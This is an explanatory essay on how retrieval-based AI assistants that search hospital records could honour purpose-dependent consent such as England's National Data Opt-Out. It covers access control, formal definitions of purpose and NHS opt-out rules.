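# Enforcing Purpose-Dependent Consent in Assistants That Search Personal Records

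## How a research opt-out meets an assistant that searches records

Purpose-dependent consent is permission to use personal data for some purposes and not for others. A familiar example in health care is the research opt-out, a person's recorded choice that their identifiable data may be used for their own direct care but not for research or planning. England runs a national scheme of this kind. Direct care is activity to prevent, investigate or treat illness in an identified person, and any other use of health data is a secondary use. The research opt-out is a purpose restriction, a rule that allows or forbids a use of data depending on the purpose.

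It is easy to see how such a rule works when research data leave a hospital as a file, because somebody can remove the people who opted out before the file is sent. It is harder to see how it works when a single program answers questions from the same records all day, some for treatment and some for research. Hospitals now run such programs. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an assistant at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. A clinician types a question about a patient's record, and a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) writes an answer with links to the notes behind each claim. Over 11 months, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks, which involved the records of 37,002 patients.

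Can an assistant of this sort reliably honour a research opt-out? The answer depends a good deal on how the search works.

### From document to answer

A language model by itself has no information about last night's blood test. Retrieval-augmented generation, which a team at Facebook introduced in 2020, supplies such information by searching for relevant text and adding it to the model's input before the model writes. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in such systems, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

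Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cleans the documents and cuts them into passages, which engineers call chunks. Passage length is a compromise, because a long passage buries its main point and a short one can break the sense of the text (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). The system for emergency doctors in *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) cuts each note at section headings and blank lines, or at a fixed length where it finds no clear paragraphs. Cutting also separates text from its surroundings, so the paragraph about a drug reaction may end up in a different passage from the header with the patient's name.

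A separate neural network, called an embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors alongside the text.

Retrieval begins when a user types a question. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the search compares it with the vector *p* of each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

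sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. The emergency system keeps five, so a doctor who types "chest pain" gets the five closest sections of that patient's record. Some systems add a re-ranker, another model that compares the question more closely with each shortlisted passage and reorders them.

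In the generation stage, the program combines the chosen passages, the question and some standing instructions into one text, called the prompt. It passes the prompt to the language model, which writes the answer.

Some assistants do more than vector search. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the record database at Keio University Hospital in Japan through a set of tools, and the model selected which tool to run. Scout searches laboratory results and medications as well as notes, in several steps. All of these methods put data about a patient into the prompt.

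The similarity formula takes only the question and the passage as inputs, not the user's identity or reason for asking. If a user types "for my paper", those words shift *q* slightly and may change the ranking, but they do not rule any passage out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes the result as a store of documents that other people wrote for other purposes, "served through a search that does not know who is asking". *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing company AI systems, calls such systems "relevance engines" and argues that relevance alone is not enough to justify handing over a document.

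### Who may see a record

The usual remedy is access control, the part of a computer system that permits or refuses each attempt to read or change something. Two versions matter here, and the standard account of both is the US standards agency's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014).

In role-based access control, an administrator attaches privileges to a job role, such as "ward doctor", and assigns people to it. When someone tries to open a record, the system checks whether their role allows it.

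Attribute-based access control uses more facts to make each decision. It checks attributes of the person, attributes of the object, the operation (reading, editing, deleting) and conditions in the environment against a written policy. The guide's examples of environment conditions are the time, the user's location and the current threat level. In its hospital example, the policy lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. A nurse who joins the department gains access because her attributes match, and nobody has to edit the rule. A role is itself an attribute, so Hu and colleagues treat role-based access control as, in some ways, a special case of attribute-based access control.

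Both versions also apply to passage search. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) states the role-based requirement that when role *r* sends a query, the *k* results may include only vectors that *r* has permission to read. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes an attribute-based system that compares a user's roles, teams and projects with each resource's attributes and denies access by default. Duke's security review of Scout covered the related question of whether protected information could leave the institution or cross from one patient's record to another's. Testers tried to pull data across patients and failed.

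These checks determine who may see which data, but a privacy promise usually limits what the data may be used for. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, give the example of a company that promises to use customer information for billing and for resolving problems with its service. This promise ties data to purposes rather than to employees or departments, and Byun and colleagues conclude that traditional access control cannot easily enforce it. They add that people differ in which uses they accept, so a single fixed rule for everyone is also inadequate. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing purpose-based systems as restricting use by declared purpose as well as by person, object and operation.

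Attribute-based control can include purpose as an attribute. Hu and colleagues allow arbitrary attributes, and *AGL-1* lists business purpose among the things a search ought to check. But while a system can get the time from a clock and a user's role from a staff database, it has no comparable source for why a doctor wants a record, so somebody has to supply the purpose.

### One patient, three requests

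In an invented case, a patient called Mrs Dunne has a research opt-out. Last year she had a checkpoint inhibitor, a cancer drug that frees the immune system to attack a tumour, and it caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. High-dose steroids settled the inflammation. One paragraph of her discharge letter records the drug, the reaction and the steroid treatment, and the hospital's assistant has indexed it as a single passage. Mrs Dunne is now back on the ward, and the assistant receives three requests.

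- (a) The ward doctor, who is preparing Mrs Dunne's treatment, asks whether her cancer drugs have ever harmed her heart and what helped.
- (b) A researcher asks for patients who had myocarditis after a checkpoint inhibitor, as candidates for a trial.
- (c) The same ward doctor, later in the same chat, asks for cases similar to Mrs Dunne's, for a paper.

The case takes the simple reading of the opt-out, on which trial recruitment and the paper both count as research.

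| Request | Who asks | What for | May this person see the passage? | Does the opt-out allow the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Ward doctor | Mrs Dunne's treatment | Yes | Yes |
| (b) | Researcher | Finding trial candidates | Depends on the hospital's rules | No |
| (c) | Same ward doctor | Finding cases for a paper | Yes | No |

The treatment question and the paper question will tend to fetch the same passage. In a made-up example with vectors shortened to two numbers each, the myocarditis passage is (0.8, 0.6), the treatment question is (0.6, 0.8), and the paper question, which asks for similar cases, is (0.96, 0.28). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The passage scores 0.96 for the treatment question and about 0.94 for the paper question. A passage about an old wrist fracture, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0.28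 and −0.35. Real vectors should show the same pattern, because few passages will be closer to a description of Mrs Dunne's case than the passage about her myocarditis.

In (a) and (c), the access check receives the same person, passage, operation and ward, and nearly the same time. An access rule based only on these inputs gives the same answer in both cases, so it cannot permit the treatment question and refuse the paper. The system also needs the request purpose, meaning the purpose it attributes to a particular question.

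Two simple fixes fail in this case. The hospital could index only patients without an opt-out. The researcher would then find nothing about Mrs Dunne, but neither would her own doctor, who might give her the same drug again. This is a wrongful refusal, which means withholding data that the restriction allows for that purpose. Or the hospital could build two indexes, a full one for the wards and a reduced one for researchers. This works for (a) and (b), where a person's role is a fair guide to their purpose. It fails for (c), because the doctor is asking from the ward. The result is a wrongful release, which means delivering data that the restriction forbids for that purpose. In addition, if the assistant keeps earlier turns in the prompt, the myocarditis passage is already there from the treatment question, and the model can use it for the paper without a new search.

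Scout's users do make research requests, though far less often than requests for direct care. Yeh and colleagues sorted Scout's tasks by purpose and found that 92.5% served direct care and 2.1% (1,714 tasks) served research or a disease registry. Among residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training, 89.9% of tasks served direct care and 6.2% served research, so trainees account for roughly 1,400 of the research tasks, or about four fifths. The published counts are by role, so they don't show how many individual doctors did both kinds of work, though it was probably more than a few. Yeh and colleagues used a language model to infer the purposes afterwards from the prompts, and for 2,460 tasks (3.1%) the prompt gave no basis for a judgement.

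Scout could not run the invented case as written, because each task is separate and limited to one patient's record, with no chat and no search across patients. Users can still work through a group of patients one chart at a time. Some apparently did, since 43.9% of the research tasks used a prompt that was used word for word on at least two patients' records.

Trial recruitment, the purpose of the researcher's request, is an active use of this technology. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) builds a query from one eligibility criterion and a patient's identifier, then retrieves the passages in that patient's notes that match it most closely. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Unlock EHR Data to Determine Trial Eligibility* reports a system that was 96% accurate in judging patients against nine groups of trial criteria.

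### What has to hold

An assistant may comply with Mrs Dunne's choice by luck, if nobody asks a question that her record would answer. To honour it reliably, the assistant has to answer her doctor's treatment question in full and keep her data out of the other two answers. That requires six things, and if any one of them fails, the assistant can't reliably honour her choice.

1. The scope of the opt-out is clear enough that one can say, for a given use, whether the opt-out forbids it.
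2. A consent record, the stored and machine-readable form of the choice, exists and reaches the system that runs the assistant.
3. Every passage about the patient carries a label, data that say whom the passage concerns and for which purposes people may use it.
4. The system has the right request purpose for each question, including a question that comes halfway through a chat about something else.
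5. A retrieval gate, ordinary program code outside the language model, compares the label with the request purpose and decides which passages may reach the model.
6. Whatever the assistant makes from those passages, such as a summary, a stored memory, a log entry or a trained model, stays under the same restriction.

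## What makes a use of data "for" a purpose

An assistant can be right about a request's purpose only if there is a fact about why the person asked. Mrs Dunne's ward doctor asks for similar cases because the doctor wants them for a paper, and that stays true even if the assistant assumes otherwise. A purpose, in this sense, is the result someone is trying to achieve by acting. Computer systems usually have to rely on something easier to observe, such as the person's role, the effect of the action or the wording of the request, and all of these can mislead.

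The purpose-based system of Byun and colleagues assigns purposes to roles and lets people in a role open data when the role's purpose matches the data's. In 2012, Tschantz, Datta and Wing objected in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* that this method gives no way to decide which purposes belong to which role, and that people in a role can do things unrelated to its purpose. They grant that the method suits a hospital that lets doctors open any record to avoid delays in an emergency.

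Effects are also a poor guide to purpose. A doctor who orders a scan to look for a tumour orders it for diagnosis, even if the scan shows nothing useful. In 1966, the philosopher Richard Taylor distinguished an action's effects, which are what it brings about, from its purpose, which is only the effect that the person wanted.

The wording of a purpose can be ambiguous. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) gives the example of a company that collects email addresses "for communication". The company can read that as billing or as marketing, although most users would want only billing. A person can also type "for treatment" when that isn't true, or give no reason.

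### "Only for" and "not for"

Some statements about purpose in privacy policies restrict nothing, such as a clinic's warning that it may disclose patients' data for public health. Tschantz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule among the statements that do restrict use. An "only for" rule forbids every purpose except those on a list. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, for example, a hospital may use a record without the patient's authorisation only for listed purposes such as treatment and billing. A "not for" rule forbids a named purpose and doesn't restrict others, as when Yahoo promised not to use the content of people's email for marketing.

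A research opt-out is most naturally a "not for" rule, since it forbids research and planning. A cautious hospital might instead program it as "only for direct care". Both versions produce the same results for Mrs Dunne's three requests, but they differ when a billing clerk needs her discharge letter. The "only for direct care" rule blocks the clerk, while the "not for research or planning" rule leaves the decision to any other rules the hospital has.

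The kind of rule also affects what counts as evidence. Showing that a search was for care establishes that the doctor complied with an "only for direct care" rule, while showing that it was for research establishes that the doctor broke a "not for research" rule. The longer report of the same work, Tschantz, Datta and Wing's *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (2012), adds that a "not for" rule requires only ignoring the forbidden purpose, not working against it. If the ward doctor looks up Mrs Dunne's heart reaction to treat her and happens to learn something that would interest a journal, the doctor has not broken the rule by looking.

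### Purpose as part of a plan

Both kinds of rule need a test for whether an action is for a purpose. Tschantz and colleagues propose that an action is for a purpose if and only if the person chose it as part of a plan that serves that purpose as well as possible.

To make this precise they use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It has five parts:

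- a set of states, which are the situations a person can be in
- a set of actions
- for each action in each state, the probabilities of the states that may follow
- a reward, which is a number for how much an action in a given state serves the purpose
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a later reward worth less than an earlier one

A plan, or strategy, assigns an action to every state. The value of a state *s* is the reward that the best plan can expect from there on:

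V(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ r(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*) ]

The sum is over the possible next states *s′*. Changing the purpose means changing only the model's reward function.

Their worked example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice with a special technique for reading X-rays. The doctor takes a patient's X-ray and sends the record to the practice. The hospital permits such referrals only for treatment, and an auditor suspects the doctor made this one for profit.

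In the auditor's model, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it is unclear, and the doctor has to send it to the practice, whose test yields a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 and everything else is worth 0. Tschantz and colleagues leave the discount factor open. With γ = 0.9, the doctor's choices after taking the X-ray have these values for treatment:

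| X-ray | Choice | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose now | 12 |
| Clear | Send it first, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear | Send it | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 |

Sending an unclear X-ray is part of the best plan for treatment, even in the 20% of cases where the practice finds nothing. Sending a clear one only delays the diagnosis, so it can't be for treatment.

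A doctor might also diagnose first and send the record afterwards. Sending it then neither delays the diagnosis nor adds any reward, so discounting alone does not rule it out. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action for stopping, and reject any plan with redundant actions, meaning ones that could be removed without making the plan do worse. This check is weaker than requiring each action to be necessary. If a doctor could reach a diagnosis through either a specialist or an MRI scan, neither is necessary, but the one the doctor picks is not redundant, because without it there would be no diagnosis.

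The verdict depends on the auditor's numbers. The example assumes that a second opinion adds nothing to a clear X-ray. If the second opinion raised the value of the diagnosis from 12 to 14, sending would be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, and the same referral would count as treatment.

### What people mean by "for"

Tschantz and colleagues checked their definition against ordinary usage with an online survey. They received 207 completed questionnaires and excluded 20 people who got two or more of eight simple comprehension questions wrong, leaving 187. Each participant read about a case worker at a hospital that shares records with outside specialists only for the purpose of treating the patient. The case worker shares a record in all four scenarios, which vary the goal of their plan and whether the specialist succeeds in treating the patient.

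| Goal of the plan | Treatment succeeded? | "Policy obeyed" | "Policy broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% | 4% |
| Cut the hospital's costs | Yes | 24% | 71% |
| Cut the hospital's costs | No | 17% | 79% |

The second and third rows matter most because the plan and the outcome conflict there. Large majorities said that the failed treatment obeyed the policy and the successful one broke it, the opposite of what they would have said if they judged purpose by outcome. The outcome still had a small effect. When the goal was to save money, 24% accepted the use if the treatment succeeded and 17% if it failed, a statistically significant difference.

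The survey has some weaknesses, most of which the full report discusses. Every scenario made the case worker's plan explicit, which may have prompted people to think in terms of plans. Some participants who saw no breach in the cost-cutting scenarios thought the sharing was for treatment because somebody trying to treat the patient would have done the same thing. On that view, the actual motive doesn't matter as long as the action fits a good one. The survey could not test this idea because the scenarios left out whether sharing the record was a sensible step for treatment.

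It also seems to support only part of the definition, because the participants judged whether an action belonged to *a* plan for treatment, while the mathematical definition requires the *best* plan.

### What a log can prove

An auditor can normally see a log of actions but not the plans behind them. So the auditor works out every sequence of actions that a doctor planning only for treatment might produce, and checks whether the logged sequence is one of them. If the log shows a clear X-ray, then a referral, then a diagnosis, it matches none of those sequences, and the auditor has proved a breach of the "only for treatment" rule.

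If the X-ray was unclear, the log matches the best plan for treatment. But it may also match a plan for profit, in which case the auditor can't tell which plan the doctor had. In the published example, the practice earns 9 whenever the doctor sends it a record. This doesn't quite work, because a doctor interested only in that money would also send clear X-rays and would have no reason to finish with a diagnosis. The example works if an insurer instead pays the practice only when a diagnosis follows a medically needed referral. Then, when the X-ray is unclear, a doctor seeking profit leaves the same log as one trying to treat the patient.

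Tschantz and colleagues conclude that a log can prove a violation of an "only for" rule, but that proving compliance is "practically impossible" in any realistic setting, because some other purpose will nearly always explain the same actions. With a "not for" rule, a log can prove compliance but not a violation. The doctor complied if no plan for profit could have produced the log, but a log that fits such a plan is inconclusive.

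In principle, then, an auditor could sometimes prove that a search of Mrs Dunne's record obeyed her opt-out by showing that no plan for research would have included that search. In practice this would be hard to show, because research is such a broad purpose that almost any passage in her record could serve some study.

Tschantz and colleagues are not much troubled by this, since a doctor whose log fits the permitted purpose is at least doing the right things, if perhaps for the wrong reasons. That is reassuring about the X-ray, because the patient got the referral a well-meaning doctor would have made. It is less reassuring about a search, where the patient's objection is usually to what happens afterwards. Two doctors can retrieve the same passage about Mrs Dunne's myocarditis for different purposes, and the difference may become visible only when one of them publishes.

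### The paper and mixed motives

The planning definition handles request (c) well when the facts are known. When the ward doctor makes the request, the assistant has already answered the treatment question. If the doctor needs nothing more to treat Mrs Dunne, a second retrieval is redundant for treatment but an obvious step in writing the paper, so the request is for research. It would still be for research if the doctor never finished the paper or had left out the words "for a paper".

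But those words matter a great deal to an observer. A doctor who is unsure how to treat Mrs Dunne might also ask for similar cases, to see what helped other patients. Without the stated reason, the request fits both purposes. To tell which one applies, the assistant would have to know whether the doctor had already settled on a treatment, which may well not be clear from the chat.

A search is harder to classify when the doctor has both purposes at once. Suppose the doctor asks a single question about Mrs Dunne's reaction, partly to choose her drugs and partly to write up her case. A natural test is whether the doctor would still have searched without one of these purposes. Here the doctor would have searched for either purpose alone, so the test does not assign the search to either.

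Van Staden and Olivier show how access control can express such mixtures in *On Compound Purposes and Compound Reasons for Enabling Privacy* (2011). They attach combinations of purposes to data, using "and", "or" and "and-not", and require the user to state reasons in a similar form. Mrs Dunne's choice would be "care and-not research", so a doctor could get the passage by giving "care" as the reason, but not by giving "care and research".

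This treats the mixed request consistently, but refusing it outright wrongly denies the part that concerns her treatment. It also gives the doctor a reason to leave out the research purpose next time. Releasing the passage for her care while preventing the doctor from using it for the paper would be better, but that requires a rule about using information as well as one about searching for it.

### Using information for a purpose

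In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), Tschantz, Datta and Wing extended their definition in this direction. Their example is an advertising network that promises not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. The network may have a good reason to open the visitor's record, and the record may include gender. The auditor has to find out whether the network used gender for marketing.

The extension uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner cannot see the true state. The planner assigns probabilities to the possible states and updates them with each observation. The example has three advertisements, and the network believes that half of its visitors are women.

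| Advertisement | Reward, woman | Reward, man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A network that looks up the gender can always earn 9, worth 8.1 after a discount of 0.9 for the extra step. Showing everyone the second advertisement earns only 7, so the network has a reason to look. To keep the promise, it must plan in what Tschantz and colleagues call simulated ignorance. It treats observations that differ only in gender as the same and makes the best plan it can, which is to show everyone the second advertisement.

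Tschantz and colleagues give a strict and a loose version of compliance. The strict version requires the network to have actually chosen its plan in simulated ignorance, while the loose one requires only that its actions match a plan it could have chosen that way. An auditor can check only the loose version, and the network can pass that test while using gender. For example, if the second advertisement comes in two equally good designs, the network can show one to women and the other to men. They reply that this use does nothing for marketing, so it must be for some other purpose.

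Each rule from the earlier work can now be satisfied in two ways. One can obey "do not use this information for research" by doing no research, or by doing research without that information. One can obey "use it only for care" by providing care, or by doing something else without it. The ward doctor may therefore write the paper, provided the doctor would have chosen the same cases and reached the same conclusions without having read Mrs Dunne's passage.

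People are probably bad at simulating ignorance, but a program doesn't have to do it if the passage never enters the prompt. We can also test directly whether a program used the passage, by running the paper request with and without it and comparing the answers. If the passage made no difference, the program satisfies a version of what computer scientists call noninterference, meaning that inputs which differ only in the protected information lead to the same output. The comparison is harder with language models because many of them give varying answers even when the prompt is the same.

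### Whose purpose the assistant serves

Tschantz and colleagues allow the planner to be a person, an organisation or a computer, so the definition could apply to the assistant itself. Some assistants, such as the one at Keio University Hospital that picks its own tools, plan in a modest sense. If such a system has a goal, it is something like answering the question.

That goal can't be used to enforce an opt-out, because the assistant would have the same purpose in all three of Mrs Dunne's requests, whether the user was treating her or writing about her. Her choice concerns what people do with her data, and the assistant's search is one step in somebody's larger plan. For this rule, then, the assistant's purpose should be taken to be its user's. The only exception is when the assistant does something that no user asked for, such as keeping a chat to improve a later version of the model. The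 purpose then belongs to whoever configured the system.

The definition is still useful inside the assistant, because we can apply the redundancy test to each step the assistant takes. Suppose the doctor asks what helped Mrs Dunne's heart last time, and the assistant also collects the records of twenty other patients that add nothing to the answer. The doctor's purpose was care, but retrieving those extra records did not serve it, so the doctor's reason for asking does not justify retrieving them.

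### Objections to purposes as rewards

Treating a purpose as a number to maximise means that an action counts as being for that purpose only if it fits an optimal plan. People often miss the best plan, as Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge. Under an "only for" rule, an honest doctor who picks the second-best test therefore looks like a violator. The audit makes the opposite error under a "not for" rule, clearing somebody who pursues profit clumsily because their actions match no optimal plan for profit.

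One of their own calculations shows how demanding the standard is. In it, doctors in a regional network may read shared records only for treatment. A doctor with a free moment can read one patient's record, which helps if that patient turns up, or study medical literature, which helps with every patient. If the chance that a particular patient comes next is 1 in 10,000, reading that record counts as treatment only when it would improve the patient's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. A sensible working rule follows, that doctors should leave a record alone unless they have some reason to expect the patient. But the standard also implies that a doctor who reads a record out of concern for the patient, when studying would have done more good on average, has not read it for treatment, and few people would describe it that way. A looser definition, requiring only that the action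 belong to some reasonable plan for the purpose, would fit both the survey and ordinary speech better, though it would be harder to compute.

Experiments on how people use the word "intend" raise another difficulty. People tend to say that somebody intended a bad side effect even when that person was not aiming at it, but they don't do the same for good ones. Philosophers call this the Knobe effect, and Tschantz and colleagues accept that it conflicts with their model. The effect could matter for an opt-out, because a patient who thinks of research on her record as a harm may not accept that a doctor who foresaw the research merely ignored it.

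The auditor also needs a full model of the situation, with probabilities and rewards, and hospitals don't have one for each question a doctor might ask. A rival approach avoids these numbers by treating a purpose as a workflow, a set of tasks with rules about their order. *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (Jafari, 2013) links access rules to workflows and uses a monitor to enforce them. De Masellis and colleagues write the workflow in temporal logic, a formal language for stating the order in which events must happen. In their example, staff at a company that finds jobs for students may not open a student's exam results until the student has opted in. Before each step, the monitor checks that the employee may use the data for that purpose, and that people with the right permissions can still complete the remaining tasks. The second check can take a lot of computation.

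A system can check workflows before it releases any data. Somebody still has to decide which workflows count as care, and Tschantz and colleagues wanted their definition to supply that judgement. The approach should suit trial recruitment, where staff go through the same eligibility criteria for each patient. It suits a ward doctor less well, because the doctor's next question often depends on the last answer.

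## What a research opt-out covers and where care ends

To program Mrs Dunne's restriction, somebody must first decide which uses of her record count as care and which other uses her opt-out forbids. England's published rules for this forbid much less than the phrase "research and planning" suggests.

### Consent, opt-out, authorisation and objection

Consent is a patient's agreement to a use of their data. It can be explicit, as when a patient signs up for a trial, or implied, as when a family doctor refers a patient to a hospital specialist and the patient expects the specialist to read the record. NHS Digital, in *What are national data opt-outs?*, accepts implied consent only for direct care, and only where the patient would reasonably expect the sharing. NHS Digital ran the health service's national data systems until 2023, when it became part of NHS England, which runs the service.

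With an opt-out, a person's data is used unless they say no. England chose this model on the advice of the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on health data. After a review, the Guardian concluded that an opt-out best balanced meeting the public's expectations about data use with giving people who have concerns a choice.

Authorisation can mean permission from a public body in place of the patient's consent, but in American health privacy law it means the patient's own signed permission.

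An objection is a person's demand that an organisation stop processing their data. Under Article 21 of the UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR, the organisation must stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Palantir NHS data platform*. The organisation therefore assesses each objection, but it has no such discretion over an opt-out that applies.

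Mrs Dunne can keep her opt-out, consent to one heart study and object to something else at the same time, so a single yes-or-no field in her record would leave out most of what she has decided.

### Five questions

England's scheme is the National Data Opt-Out. NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out* has a checklist of ten questions for organisations that use or disclose data, which can be condensed to five.

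1. Is it confidential patient information? The information must identify the patient or be likely to, must come from a setting where somebody owed the patient confidentiality, and must reveal something about their health or care.
2. Is the purpose beyond direct care? NHS Digital counts anything that doesn't meet its definition of care, including research, national clinical audits, commissioning and the running of services. Screening programmes and electronic prescriptions count as care.
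3. What is the legal basis? English common law obliges whoever holds a patient's information to keep it confidential. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows a project to use the information without consent if it gets approval, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group considers the applications. The opt-out applies only to uses that rely on this approval.
4. Does an exemption apply? There are exemptions for controlling infectious disease, for legal duties to disclose, for an overriding public interest and for a list of named programmes, such as the national cancer register. The Advisory Group can also waive the opt-out for a particular project.
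5. Has the patient given explicit consent to this specific use? If so, the consent prevails over the opt-out, whether the patient gave it before or after opting out.

Where the opt-out applies, the organisation must remove the patient's whole record before using or disclosing the data. It doesn't have to recall data it disclosed before the patient opted out. The opt-out stays in force after the patient dies.

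Most people would not expect the opt-out to depend on a study's legal basis. If three studies of heart inflammation could use Mrs Dunne's record for the same purpose, only the one relying on section 251 approval would have to leave her out. A study with her explicit consent could include her, and so could one that used properly anonymised data. Her opt-out is still a "not for" rule, but it forbids only research or planning that relies on section 251 approval.

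A program must check for a legal basis before it releases records, because access can be unlawful even when the opt-out does not apply. Suppose a doctor reads strangers' records for a paper, without the patients' consent or anyone's approval. The opt-out does not apply, because there is no section 251 approval. But the doctor has no lawful basis for reading the records, since implied consent covers only care. A program that released data whenever the opt-out didn't apply would allow this.

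The rules also apply within a single hospital. NHS Digital tells organisations to consider the opt-out whenever data leave them, and also when data stay inside but the purpose changes, if the new use relies on section 251. The purpose changes when Mrs Dunne's ward doctor moves from the treatment question to the paper.

### Finding patients for a trial

NHS Digital's *Policy considerations for specific organisations or purposes* sets out that, under the national rules, whether the researcher's request for trial candidates breaches the opt-out depends on how the search is done, although the request looked like a plain breach on the simple reading.

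| How the hospital finds candidates | Does the opt-out apply? |
|---|---|
| A researcher has section 251 approval to contact suitable patients | Yes |
| A clinician with a legitimate relationship to the patient searches | No |
| A researcher who belongs to the immediate clinical team searches | No |
| Software searches and shows names only to someone like the patient's own clinician | No |
| Every patient in the searched records has given explicit consent | No |

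The software in the fourth row could well be a retrieval assistant. A hospital could check every record, including Mrs Dunne's, against the trial criteria and send her name to her ward doctor, who could ask whether she wants to hear about the trial. The researcher would learn nothing about her unless she agreed.

Some patients would welcome this, and others would feel that the hospital had bypassed their choice. A hospital can promise more than the national scheme does, but it then has to write its own rule and tell patients about it. The assistant's designers need to know which promise they are implementing, because the correct output for the same request depends on it.

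### Audit, risk scores and missing names

Clinical audit means checking care against a standard. Suppose Mrs Dunne's ward team wants to know how many of its patients with myocarditis got steroids within a day. England's usual definition of direct care, from Fiona Caldicott's 2013 review of information governance, includes local audit by professionals who have a legitimate relationship with the patient. But NHS Digital lists national clinical audits among purposes beyond care. So answering the same question about steroids may or may not count as care, depending on who is checking and for whom. If the team later uses the same records for a journal article, the purpose has changed.

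Risk stratification means scoring patients by how likely they are to fall ill or need hospital care. A practice might use the scores to decide whom to call in for a check-up, which is known as case finding. A local health board might use them to estimate how many beds it will need. NHS Digital treats case finding as direct care when a provider involved in the patient's care does it, or when a contractor does it for that provider. In other cases it uses the legal basis as a clue to the purpose, assuming that a use that needs section 251 approval can't be direct care. This is a little circular, but the legal basis is something definite that software can check.

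The opt-out does not cover anonymised data. That includes published counts, and can include individual people's records without identifiers if access controls, contracts and other safeguards make the risk of re-identification remote.

Free text is hard to anonymise. If a program deletes Mrs Dunne's name from a passage in her discharge letter, the passage still describes a rare reaction to a particular drug, probably with dates. A stranger might not recognise her from it, but a nurse on her ward would. The legal definition of confidential patient information takes account of other data the recipient is likely to hold, so the same passage can be confidential when sent to the nurse and anonymous when sent to the stranger. An "anonymised" label is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which recipients the passage is anonymous to.

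### The dispute over the Federated Data Platform

NHS Digital's guidance clearly places service planning outside direct care. In 2026, people argued publicly about whether a whole computer platform counts as direct care.

The Federated Data Platform connects data that NHS organisations hold in separate systems. A group of suppliers led by Palantir, an American data company, won the contract in 2023. In June 2026 campaigners were protesting that outside contractors could see identifiable patient data in part of the platform. In a statement on 3 June, the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, wrote that the National Data Opt-Out did not apply to data within the platform because the platform was "currently used solely to support care delivery".

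That reason seems inconsistent with the published uses of the platform. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of parliament, lists scheduling operations and managing waiting lists, which are close to care, but also planning by hospitals, by the local boards that commission services, and by NHS England. Byrne's statement described the platform as supporting the running of services, and NHS Digital's guidance lists "managing and running" services among the purposes beyond care.

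The campaign group Good Law Project had already called the effects of the opt-out "complicated and unclear" and thought its operation might well be unlawful. *Why we're working to uphold the privacy of NHS patient data* quoted an assurance that the platform would not process opted-out patients' records for certain purposes. It also pointed out that the *Sunday Times* had published, on one weekend, both that the opt-out didn't apply to the platform and that patients could opt out of the platform.

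The campaigners have the stronger argument about purpose, but Byrne's conclusion could still be right for other reasons. NHS England receives data for national planning without names or NHS numbers, and the opt-out does not cover those data if they meet the standard for anonymisation, though removing names and numbers doesn't by itself make data anonymous. Some uses may also rest on a legal basis other than section 251. Either reason would have to hold for a particular use rather than for the platform as a whole.

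The National Data Guardian (2026) revised the statement on 28 July, after NHS England had admitted that its impact assessment was wrong about who could see identifiable data and apologised. Byrne also removed the passage about the opt-out, explaining that it went beyond the question of contractor access and might have caused confusion. She did not replace it, so the revision neither confirms nor withdraws the earlier position.

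Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* that the health minister, James Frith, told MPs in September that mistrust of Palantir was driving the increase in opt-outs, roughly 60,000 in four months. If the June statement was right, none of those opt-outs kept a record off the platform. Later that month, Stanciuc reported that more than 44,000 people had instead filed objections under Article 21, which NHS England promised to answer under data protection law.

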